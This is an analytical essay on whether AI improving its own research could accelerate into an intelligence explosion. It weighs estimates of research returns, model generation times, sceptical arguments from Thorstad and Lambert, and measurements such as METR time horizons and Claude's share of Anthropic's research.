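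Such an acceleration might be narrow. AI may improve quickly at tasks with a clear score, such as making a program run faster, because it can check its own attempts. Some of these tasks have low ceilings. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, optimization can at most double its speed. Progress could then come in a spurt that ends when the remaining work requires abilities the loop hasn't improved.

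### The weaker of two returns

Many copies of a mediocre researcher may not be able to replace one excellent researcher. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. A model that counts only total research effort implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Radford.

Tadepalli therefore separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) from efficiency (how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power). If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and the lower one determines whether growth accelerates.

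Tadepalli combines several estimates to find that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while staff numbers at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. This gives a return of 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. If research effort had tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume after counting computing power for experiments, the return would be about 0.84. The central estimate is therefore too close to 1 to determine whether feedback can outrun diminishing returns.

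The return for capability is 3.45, but this estimate relies on more assumptions. METR, an organization that evaluates AI, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than this and none longer. He infers from the lengths of 96 of METR's tasks that each doubling of the time horizon removes about 60% of the work that still needs people. Those tasks come from a test of software and research skills, and a laboratory's real work could include many more long or vague projects.

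When Tadepalli varied all the inputs at random within plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. His model leaves out limits on computing power for experiments and training, which would make acceleration harder. Efficiency was the weaker return in 80% of cases, and uncertainty about its growth rate affected the results more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined. None of the cases in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerated, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

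### How quickly the loop can turn

Developers have to design, train and test a new model before it can contribute to research. If this delay is fixed, growth cannot become infinite at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the delay the generation time, and shows that growth can do so only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If successive rounds of development take a year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit.

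Some rounds of improvement take only seconds, such as when an AI rewrites the software tools around it. But the gains soon run out if the model itself stays the same, and training a new one can take months. Forethought expects developers to shorten training when progress is fast. If software became 30 times as efficient, they could train a model with ten times as much effective computing power in a third of the time. This can delay the limit for a long time, but building and testing a model will probably always take some time.

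Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore considers it plausible that growth will go through several stages. The growth rate first rises as AI takes over the work and each round gets shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a faster exponential, and later it levels off as AI approaches some ceiling. For example, if each round makes AI 20% better, AI improves by a factor of 1.44 a year with six-month rounds and by a factor of almost 9 with one-month rounds.

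This would be a new explanation for exponential growth, based on a minimum generation time instead of steadily growing outside inputs. The minimum time can stop growth from accelerating, but growth stays exponential only if every round brings the same percentage gain. If research gets harder faster than AI improves, the gains shrink and growth slows before it reaches any ceiling.

People could also hold growth near a steady rate on purpose, by slowing AI research when progress seemed too fast and encouraging it when progress seemed too slow. Forethought compares this with the pandemic, when governments tightened restrictions as infections rose and relaxed them as infections fell. But people would need reliable measurements of software progress and would have to react within a few doublings, which is much easier when a doubling takes six months than when it takes a week.

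### Can acceleration last?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that any of these loops would accelerate for long. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he points out that an intelligence explosion requires growth to stay fast while AI improves by several orders of magnitude. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, and that physical limits eventually stop it. Replacing human researchers with AI would not help with the first problem, because the easy discoveries would already be gone.

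Thorstad's best argument is a reply to David Chalmers, another philosopher, who had claimed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, Chalmers cited how much more Alan Turing achieved in designing computers than an average person could have. Thorstad replied that a single case from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, can't show that returns will stay high. The same objection applies to estimates of r, which come from a limited period with human researchers and growing computing power.

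Diminishing returns alone don't settle whether feedback can outrun them. Thorstad cites the 18-fold fall in research productivity behind Moore's law, but transistors per chip rose about three-million-fold over the same period. If research effort had grown in proportion to the transistor count, it would have grown far more than the 18-fold rise in difficulty. An r above 1 already accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

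Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which each further 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that the same progress is therefore linear in Elo and exponential in odds. Neither scale measures how much a better AI adds to AI research, so progress in these games is weak evidence for either side.

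Acceleration must last for ten doublings to produce a thousandfold improvement. Forethought cites an estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is well over ten doublings, so a long run of improvement is not unusual in this field. But staff and computing power were also growing during those years. Forethought also argues that there is no good reason to think the limits of software lie just above human level. This is a fair reply to anyone who is sure that acceleration will end early, but it only partly meets Thorstad's demand for positive evidence.

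Nathan Lambert, who works on language models, gives more practical reasons for doubt in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He agrees that AI is becoming central to its own development, but expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. In his experience, AI agents are good at improving a single score, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together and judge whether a better score means a better product. In the later stages of training, most of the difficulty is in gaining the last few percent of performance. Managers also have to decide who gets the computing power, and those decisions will stay slow however clever the models are.

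Lambert thinks a bigger problem is that agents duplicate one another's work. A researcher may gain a lot from three or four AI agents, but few could find useful work for 300. The agents are also so similar that they tend to propose the same solutions. In Jones's equation this means a low λ. If doubling a human team raised its output by 60%, but doubling the number of AI agents raised theirs by only 30%, an r of 1.4 measured with people would fall to about 0.8 with agents.

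Developers can avoid some of this duplication by using better software to make each AI think faster or longer instead of running more copies. One recent test suggests that the models' research judgement is also improving. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with human researchers' choices at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice matched or beat the human one 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The test didn't cover typical moments, and choosing a step is easier than planning a project. Still, Lambert expected this kind of skill to remain scarce, so the trend is some evidence against his view.

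### What the measurements show

AI's role in AI research has grown quickly. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, so its accuracy depends on how well they judge the work.

If Claude did this 26% without taking any staff time and people divided their time among the remaining work, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. That is consistent with Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), which reported in August that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Each engineer was adding about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The gap between these figures suggests that writing code was not the main limit on research speed. If AI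 had at most doubled the speed of research over the 16 points in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, each point would have added no more than about 4%, instead of 9%.

The 26% estimate also suggests that Tadepalli's figure for capability may be too high. At the rate he derives from METR's data, the share of work that needs people should have fallen from 99% to about 28% in those six months. The share that people led fell only to 74%. Using this slower decline in his model would lower the return for capability from 3.45 to about 0.8, which is below the threshold. But staff may still lead a lot of work that Claude could do, so 0.8 could be too low.

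AI capabilities have improved faster than before. METR's time horizon doubled every 196 days on average from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days after 2023. Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. By the time Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, METR had found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, close to the longest METR's tests could measure.

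This speed-up began years too early to be good evidence of a self-sustaining loop. At Anthropic, AI led almost none of the research before 2026, though it helped human researchers. Growth in staff and chips, which are inputs from outside the loop, can explain much of the speed-up. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have more than doubled each year since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and the world's stock of AI chips has more than tripled each year. By an estimate that Tadepalli uses, better software accounts for only 46% of the growth in time horizons. The software part has grown at a logarithmic rate of about 0.89 a year, almost the same as the 0.86 for staff numbers.

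The time horizon can also accelerate when the underlying skill improves at a steady rate. If an AI's chance of making a mistake falls from 10% an hour to 5%, the average time between mistakes doubles from 10 hours to 20. If the chance then falls another five points, to zero, the time becomes infinite, although the AI has only become perfectly reliable at that kind of task.

Costs are falling even faster. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped about 13-fold a year. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. According to an estimate that Tadepalli cites, which excludes the effect of better hardware, the computing power needed for a given score on a science test fell about 3.2-fold a year. Research from 2024 estimated that training algorithms improved about threefold a year, while research from 2026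 estimated tenfold. The earlier estimate covers only the first stage of training, and the later one covers the whole process. If they measured the same thing, the increase would be a strong sign of acceleration, since growth in staff and chips did not double.

AI progress has sped up and AI does more of the research, but measurements that account for growth in computing power and staff don't yet show feedback outrunning diminishing returns. Such an effect would be slow to appear in them, because most of the rise in Claude's share of research happened within the six months before August 2026, and the models that research produced had hardly begun to contribute to the next ones.

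Better AI also earns money that pays for more chips, so computing power is only partly an outside input. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's yearly revenue at over $40 billion in August 2026, three times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic's revenue rose ninefold during 2025. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's revenue had hardly changed in the two months to the end of November. AI companies still fund most of their spending with investors' money, so for now this loop depends as much on what investors expect AI to earn as on what it earns.
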